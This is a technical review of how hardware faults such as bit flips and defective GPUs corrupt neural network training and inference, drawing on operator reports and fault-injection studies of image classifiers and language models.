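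ECC may also remove mostly harmless errors. In the 2022 tests it cut silent errors in three image networks by only 14 to 22 percent, and most of the errors it removed had not affected the networks' answers. In YOLOv1, an early object detector, 61 percent of the silent errors that remained with ECC changed the result, compared with 8 percent without it. These figures would mean that ECC made serious errors more common, which is hard to believe, so the size of the jump is doubtful. A rise in the share is still plausible, because ECC corrects the memory faults that damage one entry or one line but not the scheduling faults that damage whole blocks.

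### What operators have seen

Radiation causes a small share of silent errors in data centres. Meta (2025) attributes many of these errors to defects in the silicon, and describes a case where one miscalculation caused rows of data to go missing from an application. It puts the historical level of radiation-type bit flips at one fault per million devices. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarizing Meta's findings, gives about one per thousand for silent corruption in modern accelerators. These figures count different kinds of fault and cover no stated time period, so they are better evidence of a trend than of a failure rate.

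Training a large language model occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, so even rare faults are a practical concern. *Partial Detectors* (Herault) reproduces Meta's figures for 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Silent data corruption caused six unexpected interruptions, or 1.4 percent of the total, while failures of the GPUs' main memory caused 72. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google has reported a silent corruption event every one to two weeks on its own chips.

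The most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's AEGIS system, which checks calculations during training by using checksums and comparing repeated runs of the same calculation. Over 35 million GPU hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

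This is probably an undercount, because AEGIS ran some of its checks on only a sample of calculations to save time, and other methods found one faulty GPU that it missed. But 13 of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the bad GPUs. The rate therefore depends on how well an operator screens its machines.

All the faults recurred on the same GPUs. AEGIS could have caught one-off errors too, so this is evidence that persistent defects dominate, at least in the calculations it checked. The errors were also far from uniformly random. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and saw only three different wrong results. The GPU sometimes gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity when the correct value was about $-8.6 \times 10^{20}$. The errors appeared only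 when the inputs fell within certain ranges. On another GPU, wrong values came mostly in runs of four and repeated at regular intervals across the output. Lei and colleagues traced them to a single execution unit. A third case was a typical bit flip in memory, but ECC never reported it.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40 percent appeared around a year into service, which suggests ageing. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Some errors were enormous, while one GPU's were smaller than 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC counts all looked normal. The two studies agree closely, but they come from one company and may include some of the same GPUs, so neither independently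 confirms the other.

### Faults during training

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. A wrong calculation can therefore alter the weights and affect all later training, not just one answer. In one ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs, a fault made both the loss and the size of the weight adjustments jump. Engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

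Such spikes are hard to diagnose because software bugs and unstable training settings also cause them. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that started from the same saved model on the same cluster. Six had loss spikes at different points, and others ran normally. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. Other faults caused misleading crashes. In one case, a GPU corrupted an array that assigned pieces of text to parts of the model, and the program stopped several lines later, in correct code, with an error about mismatched sizes.

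Many faults leave no obvious trace. To see how much damage could go unnoticed in the loss, Zheng and colleagues changed a random tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent. The loss at first differed from that of an undamaged run by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On defective GPUs, too, internal values went wrong well before the loss did. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a run was free of corruption. A model's answers to particular questions can also change without a visible change in its loss or average accuracy.

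Controlled experiments produce a similar range of outcomes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* injected intermittent faults into the GPU instructions that multiply matrices. Some acted like harmless noise, while others caused loss spikes, stalled progress or made training diverge, meaning that the loss grew out of control. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used real defective machines, which a cloud provider had withdrawn from service, and compared training on them with training on healthy ones. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also used faulty hardware, and found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

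### What a random single fault can represent

Flipping one randomly chosen bit is a reasonable stand-in for one particle strike on unprotected memory. It is also useful for measuring sensitivity, or how much a network's answers depend on a particular bit or layer, regardless of what might corrupt it. Estimating a real machine's failure rate from sensitivity requires more information, including how long each number stays in the hardware, which circuits are protected, and how often control faults occur.

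Random single flips are a poor model of a defective GPU, which can corrupt many calculations in the same reply. Suppose a model needs 100,000 matrix multiplications to write a reply, and a faulty unit corrupts one in every 10,000. Each reply will involve about ten corrupted multiplications. A network that tolerates any one of these errors might still fail when all ten occur. If only certain values trigger the fault, some prompts could also be affected far more than others, and an average over random flips would not reveal this.

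Simulating such a defect is difficult even when its location is known, because the chip's scheduler determines which calculations reach the broken unit. In an example from Omland and colleagues, an accelerator with 16 arithmetic arrays runs ten matrix multiplications, each using four arrays, and there are about $10^{46}$ ways to assign the work. They suggest simulating a best case and a worst case instead, which gives a range for the probability of failure.

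## Why do most bit flips do nothing while a few ruin the network?

Researchers first worked out why some bit flips affect a network much more than others by studying image classifiers, whose layers are simple enough to trace a wrong number through to the final answer.

### Following one wrong number

The classifiers in the early studies are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. Each grid produces a map of activations that shows where its pattern appears. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative activations to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of the map. Some networks add a normalization step. Most end with a few fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all of the previous layer's activations as input. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

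Suppose a patch contains the values −0.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 1.1. The rectifier turns −0.5 into 0, and pooling keeps only the 2.0. If a fault changes −0.5 to −0.9, the rectifier removes the error, as it would even an error of $-10^{38}$. If a fault changes 0.8 to 1.3, pooling removes the error because 2.0 is still the largest value. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 gets through, but the next layer might multiply it by a weight of 0.05, leaving an error of 0.005 in a sum of hundreds of terms. By the last layer the scores may have moved by a few hundredths, which doesn't change the answer if "cat" leads "dog" by 9.0 to 6.5.

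Suppose a flip in the top exponent bit turns 0.8 into about $2.7 \times 10^{38}$. The rectifier passes this value because it is positive, and pooling keeps it because it is the largest. In every unit that takes it as input, the other terms of the sum become negligible, so the unit's output is either enormous or zero, depending on the sign of a single weight. The same happens in later layers. The final scores then depend on the weights between the fault and the output, and hardly at all on the image.

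If a flip makes a stored weight huge, the network may give the same answer to almost every image, which is right about 10 percent of the time when there are ten equally common classes. The simplest case is a bias, a stored constant that a unit adds to its sum. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) describes flips in the top exponent bit of the last layer's biases, in networks that assign a class to each pixel. The network then always predicts the corresponding class if the bias is positive, and never predicts it if the bias is negative.

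### Which bits and layers matter

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) made one of the first large measurements of these effects. They simulated four classifiers: ConvNet, a five-layer network that distinguishes ten classes, and the larger AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, which distinguish 1,000. The simulations used three floating-point and three fixed-point number formats. The researchers injected 3,000 random bit flips, one per run, into each latch (a small storage circuit) of the simulated arithmetic units. A flip counted as silent data corruption if it changed the network's top choice.

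In 32-bit floating point, only 0.38 percent of the flips changed AlexNet's answer. Flips in the high exponent bits caused nearly all the damage, and flips from 0 to 1 were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0. Sign flips had little effect because most of the correct values are close to zero, so reversing the sign changes them only slightly.

The fixed-point results show most clearly that the size of the error matters. A fixed-point number has no exponent and a set number of bits before and after the point. Two of the formats were 32 bits long, but one had 5 integer bits and could represent values up to about 32, while the other had 21 and could represent values up to about 2 million. The networks did not need the wider range, which only allowed larger errors. AlexNet's rate of wrong answers was 7.19 percent in the wide format, about 240 times the rate in the narrow one. In CaffeNet, flipping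 the bit at one position near the top of the number changed the answer 26.65 percent of the time in the wide format and 0.22 percent in the narrow one.

Li and colleagues also compared the wrong values with each layer's normal range. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80 percent of the wrong values that changed the answer were outside that range, compared with 9.67 percent of the harmless ones. So an abnormal value is a good warning sign, although a fifth of the harmful errors were within the normal range.

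Rectifiers and pooling removed about 84 percent of the faults in AlexNet before they reached the last layer. Of the faults that reached it, only 5.5 percent on average changed the network's top choice. A check that compared every internal number with a fault-free copy would therefore raise many alarms about errors that never affect an answer.

The effect of a fault also depended on the layer. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely mattered, because both layers end in local response normalization. This divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations at the same position in neighbouring maps, which shrinks huge values. When Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer, the gap between the faulty and correct activations fell sharply after normalization. In ConvNet and NiN, which don't use this normalization, the gap stayed roughly constant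 from layer to layer.

The fully connected layers were the most sensitive because they spread an error to every unit and are close to the final scores. Later layers also tend to produce smaller values. AlexNet's first layer normally produces values between about −692 and 663, and its last layer values between −5.5 and 15.8. An error of 100 would be within the normal range of the first layer but far outside that of the last.

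Later studies only partly support the finding about layers. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) also found that faults in fully connected layers did more harm than faults in convolutional ones. But when Bires and colleagues tested every possible flip in the activations of ResNet8, the three earliest layers were among the most failure-prone. An early error passes through more steps that might remove it, but it can also spread through more layers. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the network's design, so protecting the last layers is not a safe general rule. The finding about bits held up better, since the top exponent bit also caused the most failures in ResNet8.

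### From wrong answers to failures per billion hours

To turn the chance that a flip changes an answer into a failure rate, Li and colleagues multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{flips per megabit} \times \text{megabits} \times P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{flip}).$$

Researchers estimated how often bit flips would cause failures in Eyeriss, an accelerator with a published design, which they scaled up to a newer manufacturing process. They assumed 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours, so its main buffer, which would hold 784 kilobytes (6.1 megabits), would suffer about 125 flips per billion hours. In ConvNet, 69.7 percent of the flips in this buffer changed the network's answer, which gives 87 failures per billion hours. In AlexNet, only 0.16 percent did, which gives 0.2 failures per billion hours.

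Adding Eyeriss's other buffers raises the total to about 157 for ConvNet and 3 to 4 for the three larger networks. The limit of 10 in the car-safety standard ISO 26262 applies to the entire chip that runs the network. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year. They would have about 57 such errors a year at ConvNet's rate, and fewer than four at the permitted limit.

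Li and colleagues conclude that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the standard by orders of magnitude. Among the buffer results, only ConvNet exceeds the full limit of 10, and a car is unlikely to use a five-layer network with ten classes. The larger networks exceed only the small share of the limit allotted to the accelerator, so the size of the excess depends on how engineers divide the limit among components.

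Li, Hari and colleagues collected similar estimates from later studies of classifiers and driving networks in their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. In nearly all of them, between 0.1 and 1.6 percent of faults changed the output. The studies used different fault models and number formats, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but all of them found that most faults are harmless. The retrospective nevertheless credits the 2017 work with overturning the belief that this built-in tolerance made networks safe from soft errors.

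### Half the weights are vulnerable, but few of their bits

Good evidence supported the belief that networks tolerate faults. Engineers routinely remove a large share of a network's weights, or add slight noise to all of them, with little loss of accuracy. In one experiment on a small image classifier, random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million weights reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked at the worst case for each weight instead of the average. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth, for instance from 80 percent to below 72. They tested every bit of every weight in eight small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so in each of the five largest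 networks they sampled 20,000 weights, flipped only the top exponent bit and used a tenth of the test images.

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 41 and 51 percent of the weights were vulnerable. Most of the networks had at least one weight where a single bit flip reduced accuracy by over 90 percent.

Flipping the first exponent bit causes most of the damage, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 0.5. Most weights have a size between about 0.00003 and 2, so their exponent bits start with 0111. Flipping the 0 multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$, while flipping any of the three 1s makes it smaller. Hong and colleagues counted the damaging flips in each direction in five networks. In the largest network, they found 1,185,964 from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0.

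The rectifier explains why only about half of the weights are vulnerable. The activations that enter a layer are usually zero or positive, so a huge negative weight produces a huge negative sum, which the rectifier sets to zero. A huge positive weight produces a huge positive sum, which the rectifier lets through. To test this explanation, Hong and colleagues trained one of the digit networks with PReLU, an activation function that lets negative values through on a reduced scale. The vulnerable share rose from 50 to 99 percent. Even with ordinary rectifiers, negative weights in the first and last layers are vulnerable too.

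These results fit the finding that most flips are harmless. In VGG16, 42 percent of the weights were vulnerable, but usually in only one of their 32 bits. A random flip would therefore seriously reduce accuracy about 1.3 percent of the time (42/32), or slightly more often if other bits sometimes matter. At that rate, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 damaging ones, so the earlier experiment with 2,600 wrong weights must have involved milder errors or a safer number format. The old belief holds for many small changes spread across a network but not for a single enormous change.

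For AlexNet, the same calculation gives 1.5 percent, about four times the rate that Li and colleagues measured, even though a fault must do far more damage to remove a tenth of the network's accuracy than to make it get one image wrong. The rate is probably higher because weights are reused. Unlike a fault in a latch, a wrong weight affects every image and, in a convolutional layer, every position within the image.

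Doubling the width of the layers in a digit-recognition network left the vulnerable share at 50 percent. Batch normalization combined with dropout reduced the share by only a few points at best. In a trained network, batch normalization rescales activations with averages saved from training, so it cannot react to a sudden huge value. Local response normalization, which helped in AlexNet, can react because it calculates its divisor from the current activations, including the faulty one.

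Limiting the activations worked much better. When Hong and colleagues replaced AlexNet's rectifiers with a version that caps activations at 6, the vulnerable share fell from 47 to 2.8 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 56.5 to 39.8 percent, because some correct activations are larger than 6. Setting each layer's limit at the largest value it normally produces avoided this loss and still reduced the vulnerable share to 5.3 percent. In VGG16, the same adjustment reduced it from 41 to 12 percent. This is the best evidence that huge activations cause the damage, because the flipped weights were just as wrong as before and only their effect on later layers was limited. In their retrospective, Li and colleagues report a similar result for Ranger, which restricts values to their normal range and made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient.

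### Newer networks

Most of these classifiers date from between 2012 and 2016. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, repeated the test of bit positions on 16 models. Five are image classifiers, including three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). They flipped the same bit in every value at a chosen point in the network, rather than flipping one bit once. In all three floating-point formats tested, all five classifiers stayed within one percentage point of their normal accuracy whichever mantissa bit was flipped. Larger losses began only among the exponent bits.

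This test is far harsher than a single flip, so it provides very strong evidence that flips in the mantissa bits are harmless in classifiers. For the exponent bits, it shows which positions are dangerous but not how often one random flip would cause a wrong answer. The general pattern was similar in networks with and without attention, and Mubarik and colleagues attribute it to the number format rather than the network's design.

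Image generators were less tolerant. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from text, tolerated flips in only the lowest four of BF16's seven mantissa bits. A plausible reason is that a classifier discards small errors when it picks the highest score, whereas a generator passes them on to the picture. In one of these generators, Mubarik and colleagues also compared bit flips with smooth random noise of the same variance. The flips reduced image quality by 28 to 40 decibels more than the noise did, on a standard scale. The total amount of noise therefore predicts damage poorly when most of the noise is concentrated in a few values.

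There is also some evidence that transformers resist flips better than convolutional networks. *Global Clipper* (2024) found this for object detectors, with both single flips and groups of ten.

### When fewer bits help and when they hurt

If huge values cause most of the damage, a format that cannot represent them should prevent it. Hong and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. When the weights were stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, 49 percent of them were vulnerable. When they were stored as 8-bit integers, none of the 62,600 weights were vulnerable. A binarized version, in which almost every weight is either −1 or 1, had 623 vulnerable weights, or 1 percent. About 570 of them were in the last layer or the first convolutional layer, which the method does not binarize.

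The 8-bit result applies only to the weights, and a saved network contains more than weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), Gongye and Fei flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the file of an 8-bit digit classifier and ran every damaged version on a commercial accelerator. About 64 percent of the flips had no effect, and 15 percent caused a minor loss of accuracy. Another 4.5 percent reduced accuracy by more than a fifth, and 17 percent crashed the program or froze the system. In the part of the file that holds the weights and biases, only 0.33 percent of the bits caused any of these serious failures. Most of the other serious failures came from flips in the instructions and tables that control the accelerator.

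Weights and biases make up only about a tenth of this tiny file. In a network with millions of weights, they would probably take up much more of the file, so the overall share of dangerous bits should be lower.

Some of the dangerous instructions contained scaling factors, which nearly all quantized networks need. A quantized layer multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products into a 32-bit sum, then divides the sum by a scaling factor so that the result fits into 8 bits again. Gongye and Fei give the example of a scaling factor of 134, which is 10000110 in binary. Flipping its top bit leaves 6, so the layer's outputs become about 22 times too large and most of them hit the top or bottom of the permitted range. The next layer then receives little more than a pattern of highs and lows. The harmful flip here is from 1 to 0, because dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. For floating-point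 weights, Hong and colleagues found that flips from 0 to 1 did the harm.

In an 8-bit version of ResNet-18 that normally classified 72.2 percent of images correctly, flipping the top bit of one layer's scaling factor reduced accuracy to chance, or one in 1,000, in more than half of the layers. In the deeper ResNet-50, this happened in 35 percent of cases. Layers with a residual connection, a path that carries earlier activations around a layer and adds them back afterwards, were less affected because some undamaged information still got through. ResNet-18 has only 17 of these scaling factors and more than 11 million weights, so a random flip would almost never hit a scaling factor.

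Binarized networks have a different weakness. Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020), in *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*, injected faults into one-bit and two-bit classifiers running on a reconfigurable chip, with 2,000 trials per condition. The 76.7 percent drop in accuracy they report came from the worst trial with 100 accumulated flips, in which a digit classifier fell from 98.4 to 22.9 percent. On average, a single flip barely changed accuracy, and 100 flips in the weights lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

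Faults in the activation data did more damage because the network kept reusing the wrong values. After 100 flips in the activations, a one-bit classifier of everyday objects lost 5.3 points of its 80.5 percent accuracy, while the two-bit version lost 0.7. Khoshavi and colleagues infer that using fewer bits makes a network more vulnerable, but this comparison overstates the difference because the one-bit network has half as many bits, so 100 flips give it twice the bit error rate. At the same error rate, after 50 flips, it lost 2.0 points, which is about three times the two-bit network's loss rather than seven.

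Using fewer bits therefore helps as long as it reduces how far a flip can move a value relative to the other values in the layer. Switching from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers does this and also leaves a quarter as many bits for faults to hit. One-bit values have no low-order bits, where a flip would hardly matter, so every flip turns a value into its opposite. The number of bits alone is a poor guide, since the two fixed-point formats whose error rates differed by a factor of 240 were both 32 bits long. The damage also depends on how many calculations use the corrupted number, which is why an 8-bit network can survive a flip in almost any weight but fail completely when one scaling factor is wrong.

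## How do language models fail when a bit flips?

A language model may write hundreds of tokens, and a flipped bit can turn all of them into nonsense or change one digit in the middle of a calculation. An image classifier gives only one answer per image, so a fault either changes that answer or doesn't. Most of the evidence on how language models fail comes from four studies. Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults across five kinds of task, and Huang and colleagues used LLMFI to find when and where a fault does the most harm. Chai and colleagues corrupted GPU instructions, which can also crash the program. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated chips that make arithmetic errors because they run at low voltage to save energy.

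| Study | Injected fault | Number of weights | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One or two flips in an activation, or two in a weight | 1.5 to 32 billion | Lower test scores |
| Huang and colleagues | Usually one flip in an activation or a weight | 3.8 to 42 billion | Lower test scores |
| Chai and colleagues | One to eight flips in GPU instructions | 0.1 to 3.2 billion | Crashes and changed outputs |
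| Xie and colleagues | Many errors in the results of matrix multiplications | 1.3 to 7 billion | Lower test scores, worse prediction of text |

### Wrong weights and wrong activations

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On average, a fault lowered a model's score by 2.28 percent of its fault-free value. The largest loss was 13.09 percent, for Qwen with a faulty weight on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Falcon lost 9.36 percent under the same conditions. The researchers used standard subsets of 100 questions for the common tests, so the millions of trials give precise results for those questions but less certain results for others.

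Faults in weights consistently did more damage than faults in activations. The reason lies in how a layer processes text. Its input is a table of numbers with one row for each token, and it multiplies this table by its own table of weights. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of the output is

$$y_{ij} = x_{i1}w_{1j} + x_{i2}w_{2j} + \dots + x_{in}w_{nj}.$$

The weight $w_{1j}$ appears in this sum for every row $i$. If it is wrong, all of column $j$ is wrong, so every token in the text has one wrong number in its row. The next layer combines all the numbers in each row, so its entire output is wrong.

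If a fault instead corrupts the single activation $y_{ij}$, only row $i$ is wrong in the next layer. The other tokens remain correct until an attention step carries information from token $i$ to later tokens. A normalization step usually comes before that attention step. In an example that Sun and colleagues traced through a model, normalization brought the enormous values in the damaged row back to an ordinary size before they could spread. This doesn't fully repair the row, because normalization also shrinks its correct values to nearly zero, but a model can often answer a question without one of the tokens in a long prompt.

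### Crashes, gibberish and plausible errors

Sun and colleagues changed only numbers inside the model, which rarely crashes the program. Chai and colleagues instead flipped random bits in the GPU instructions of six small models. With one flip per run, 21.7 percent of runs on average either crashed or produced a different output. With eight flips per run, 85.6 percent did. If each flip had an independent 21.7 percent chance of causing a failure, eight flips would cause one in $1 - 0.783^8$, or 86 percent, of runs. This close match suggests that the faults mostly acted independently.

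Over 90 percent of the crashes came from invalid memory addresses, invalid registers and similar errors. Even a flip in a low-order bit crashed the program 10 to 20 percent of the time, because a small error in an address can make it invalid. Silent errors depended much more on which bit flipped, occurring in less than 1 percent of runs for low-order bits and up to 24 percent for the top exponent bit. Chai and colleagues examined 200 silent errors and attributed 89 percent to wrong numerical values. In one case, a number jumped from about 0.2 to $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. The other 11 percent involved wrong addresses, for example when the GPU wrote a correct result to the wrong place.

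Among runs that finish, Sun and colleagues distinguish distorted outputs, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, from subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain incorrect information. On GSM8K, memory faults distorted 13.28 percent of outputs, while computation faults distorted about 1 percent. These figures seem to be for Qwen, since computation faults distorted fewer than 0.1 percent of Falcon's outputs. Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in every condition except Qwen with a faulty weight.

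The 13.28 percent figure is close to what a single bit would produce, since two random bits out of 16 include the top exponent bit 12.5 percent of the time. Almost every flip of that bit in one of Qwen's weights may therefore have made the model output gibberish. In the image classifiers tested in 2019, only about half of the weights were vulnerable in this way, because rectifiers blocked huge negative values. Language models let negative values through most of their layers, which may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues also found that flips in the highest two bits caused most distorted outputs and that flips in the mantissa bits caused none.

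Huang and colleagues also tested the importance of the top exponent bit. They flipped each bit position in turn in the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, as it processed yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test. Its normal accuracy was 84 percent. Flips in the top exponent bit reduced this to 62.79 percent, whereas accuracy stayed above 80 percent for every other bit. One random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit, so that bit alone should lower average accuracy by 21.2/16, or about 1.3 points. The measured loss from random flips at the same stage was 1.29 points, so the top exponent bit accounts for essentially all of it.

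Subtly wrong answers can come from flips in many more positions. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the model carried the mistake through to its final answer. Huang and colleagues also saw a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese. Gibberish and a change of language are easy to notice, but a reader would have to redo the calculation to find the wrong sign. Sun and colleagues compared answers with the reference solution rather than the golden run, so their "subtly wrong" category may include questions that the undamaged model also got wrong.

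### Why longer answers suffer more

Sun and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.65 percent on multiple-choice tests and 3.2 percent on tasks where the model had to write text. A multiple-choice answer changes only if the fault lifts another option's score above that of the original choice. In a longer answer, the fault can change any token, and one changed token can affect all those after it. The loss was largest in mathematics, averaging 3.85 percent on GSM8K, because one wrong step usually ruins the result, while a translation with one wrong word still gets most of its marks.

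TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods, was the least affected test. Scores changed by 0.04 percent on average, and faults in activations raised some of them. The higher scores probably don't mean that damage makes models more truthful, because if a model often picks the wrong option, changing its answers at random will correct some of them.

Huang and colleagues found the same general pattern with different models. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B on 13 tasks. The largest average losses were 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks (in BoolQ) and 5.01 points on tasks that require a written answer (in HumanEval, a programming test). These losses are in different units from Sun and colleagues' worst case of 13.09 percent. As a share of the undamaged models' scores, they are 5 percent for BoolQ and 12 percent for HumanEval,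 where the undamaged models solved only 42.43 percent of the problems.

Chai and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. GSM8K was among the tests on which faults did less damage, with some models still answering correctly about 60 percent of the time after eight faults, while performance on summarization and text prediction declined most steeply. Their evidence is much weaker, because instruction-level injection is so slow that they used only one question or passage per test. They also chose questions that the undamaged model consistently answered correctly. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, solves only about 1 percent of GSM8K problems, so the problem it was tested on can hardly have been typical.

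Writing more text can also help a model recover. Sun and colleagues compared models that wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K (chain of thought) with the same models told to give only the final number. Computation faults during the reasoning barely affected the final answer, and memory faults did less damage than they did without reasoning. A model can write a wrong token and still reach the right result, for instance if the token was unimportant or a later step corrects it. However, the comparison for computation faults is somewhat uneven, because the researchers injected them only into the reasoning when the model wrote it out, and into the answer itself when it didn't.

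Beam search can also help a model recover. The model keeps several candidate continuations as it generates text, rather than committing to the best token at each step, and finally chooses the one with the highest overall probability. A corrupted token usually makes its candidate less probable, so the model chooses a different one. Sun and colleagues found a clear benefit for two models fine-tuned for translation and summarization, but the improvement for general-purpose models was not statistically significant. Two candidates gave most of the protection, and adding more mainly increased the running time.

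### The first token and other critical moments

Which kind of fault does more harm depends partly on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues tested three models on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, and on HumanEval. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on average on each test at each stage.

| Test and fault | Prompt | First token | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, wrong activation | 0.58 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
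| ARC, wrong weight | 1.38 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, wrong activation | 2.26 | 3.95 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, wrong weight | 4.21 | 5.01 | 0.58 |

On ARC, activation faults do more harm when the model generates the first token than when it processes the prompt. The first token is the answer, so a fault at that stage always hits the calculation that decides it, whereas a fault during prompt processing hits only one token among many. Weight faults do more harm during prompt processing, because a wrong weight corrupts a whole column of the layer's output, which has a row for each of the prompt's hundreds of tokens. At the first-token stage, LLMFI processes only the last token of the prompt, so the output has one row and the wrong weight corrupts one number. On HumanEval, the model goes on to write an entire program with the wrong weight still in place, and weight faults again do more harm than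 activation faults.

The two studies therefore agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory faults are worse, while Huang and colleagues emphasize the danger of computation faults at the first token. A fault does more damage if it is in a weight that the model reuses many times or in an activation at the deciding token. The number of flipped bits is not the main reason for the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues found memory faults worse even when they compared two flips in a weight with two in an activation. A second flip does increase the loss, however. Phi averaged 65.5 percent over all 13 tasks without a fault, 63.97 percent with one flip in a weight and 61.92 percent with two. The loss roughly doubled, as expected if the damage comes mainly from the top exponent bit and a second flip doubles the chance of hitting it.

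In longer answers, a fault does more damage at some tokens than at others. Huang and colleagues gave Phi one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth decoding step from the 4th to the 64th. Phi still solved the problem nearly every time at most steps, but at two steps its accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. They suggest that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation, and that a fault during a word like "the" does little. Across the wider tests, faults in early decoding steps were harder to recover from than faults in later ones.

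Adding solved examples to the prompt also made Phi's answers harder for faults to change. Its accuracy on ARC under first-token faults rose from 78.46 percent with no examples to 81.76 percent with ten, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable. One likely reason is that examples increase the model's confidence in its answer, which widens the answer margin.

Xie and colleagues studied text generation on a summarization test and GSM8K. Errors while the model processed the prompt did more harm than errors during decoding, because they also corrupted the KV cache that every later token relies on. Direct flips in that cache raise separate detection problems, and in Huang and colleagues' tests they did less damage than flips in weights.

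### Which parts of the model are most sensitive

In the first-token tests, faults in the last three or four transformer blocks did the most harm. On ARC, Phi scored 81.26 to 82.21 percent with a fault in one of its first 29 blocks and 80.16 to 80.39 percent with a fault in one of the last three. The pattern was consistent across models, but the difference was only one or two points, and even a fault in an early block lowered the score by three or four. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction, since an error in an early block passes through many later steps that can weaken it, while an error in the last block goes almost directly into the scores for the next token.

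Other studies found weak points elsewhere. Xie and colleagues found that earlier blocks were more vulnerable. Chai and colleagues measured an error rate of nearly 30 percent for the first block of Llama 3.2 3B and much lower rates for later blocks, but the most sensitive blocks of GPT-2 Large were scattered through the model. The timing of the faults may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues injected faults after the model had stored correct results for the prompt. Xie and colleagues injected them while the model was still processing the prompt, so an error in an early block could spread between tokens and enter the stored results of every later block. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

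Differences between parts of the same block were larger. The multilayer perceptron in each block has a layer that expands a token's list of activations, from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 in Phi, and a later layer, the down-projection, that shrinks the list back to its original size. When Huang and colleagues injected faults into different parts of the last block, the expanding layer was the most robust and the down-projection the most fragile. Faults in the down-projection lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 points in Phi and by about 10 points in each of the other two models.

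Their explanation is that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, where it partly averages out, while shrinking concentrates it. But LLMFI corrupts a layer's output, so a fault in the down-projection appears after the shrinking, which therefore can't concentrate it. The explanation makes more sense when applied to the computation after the fault. A wrong number from the expanding layer is one of thousands of inputs to the down-projection, which multiplies it by mostly small weights. A wrong number from the down-projection goes straight into the representation that all later blocks use.

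Xie and colleagues offer a different explanation, which fits more of the evidence. In both models they studied, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, they found two sensitive layers: the one that shrinks the list at the end of the multilayer perceptron, and the one at the end of the attention step. The attention layer doesn't shrink anything in these models, but a normalization step follows both layers.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, most of them close to zero and a few large. Normalization rescales the whole list by an amount that depends mostly on the large numbers, so a big error in one number changes every number in the list. Errors in other parts of the block have less effect. For example, attention converts its scores into shares between 0 and 1, so even an enormous wrong score can't become a share greater than 1.

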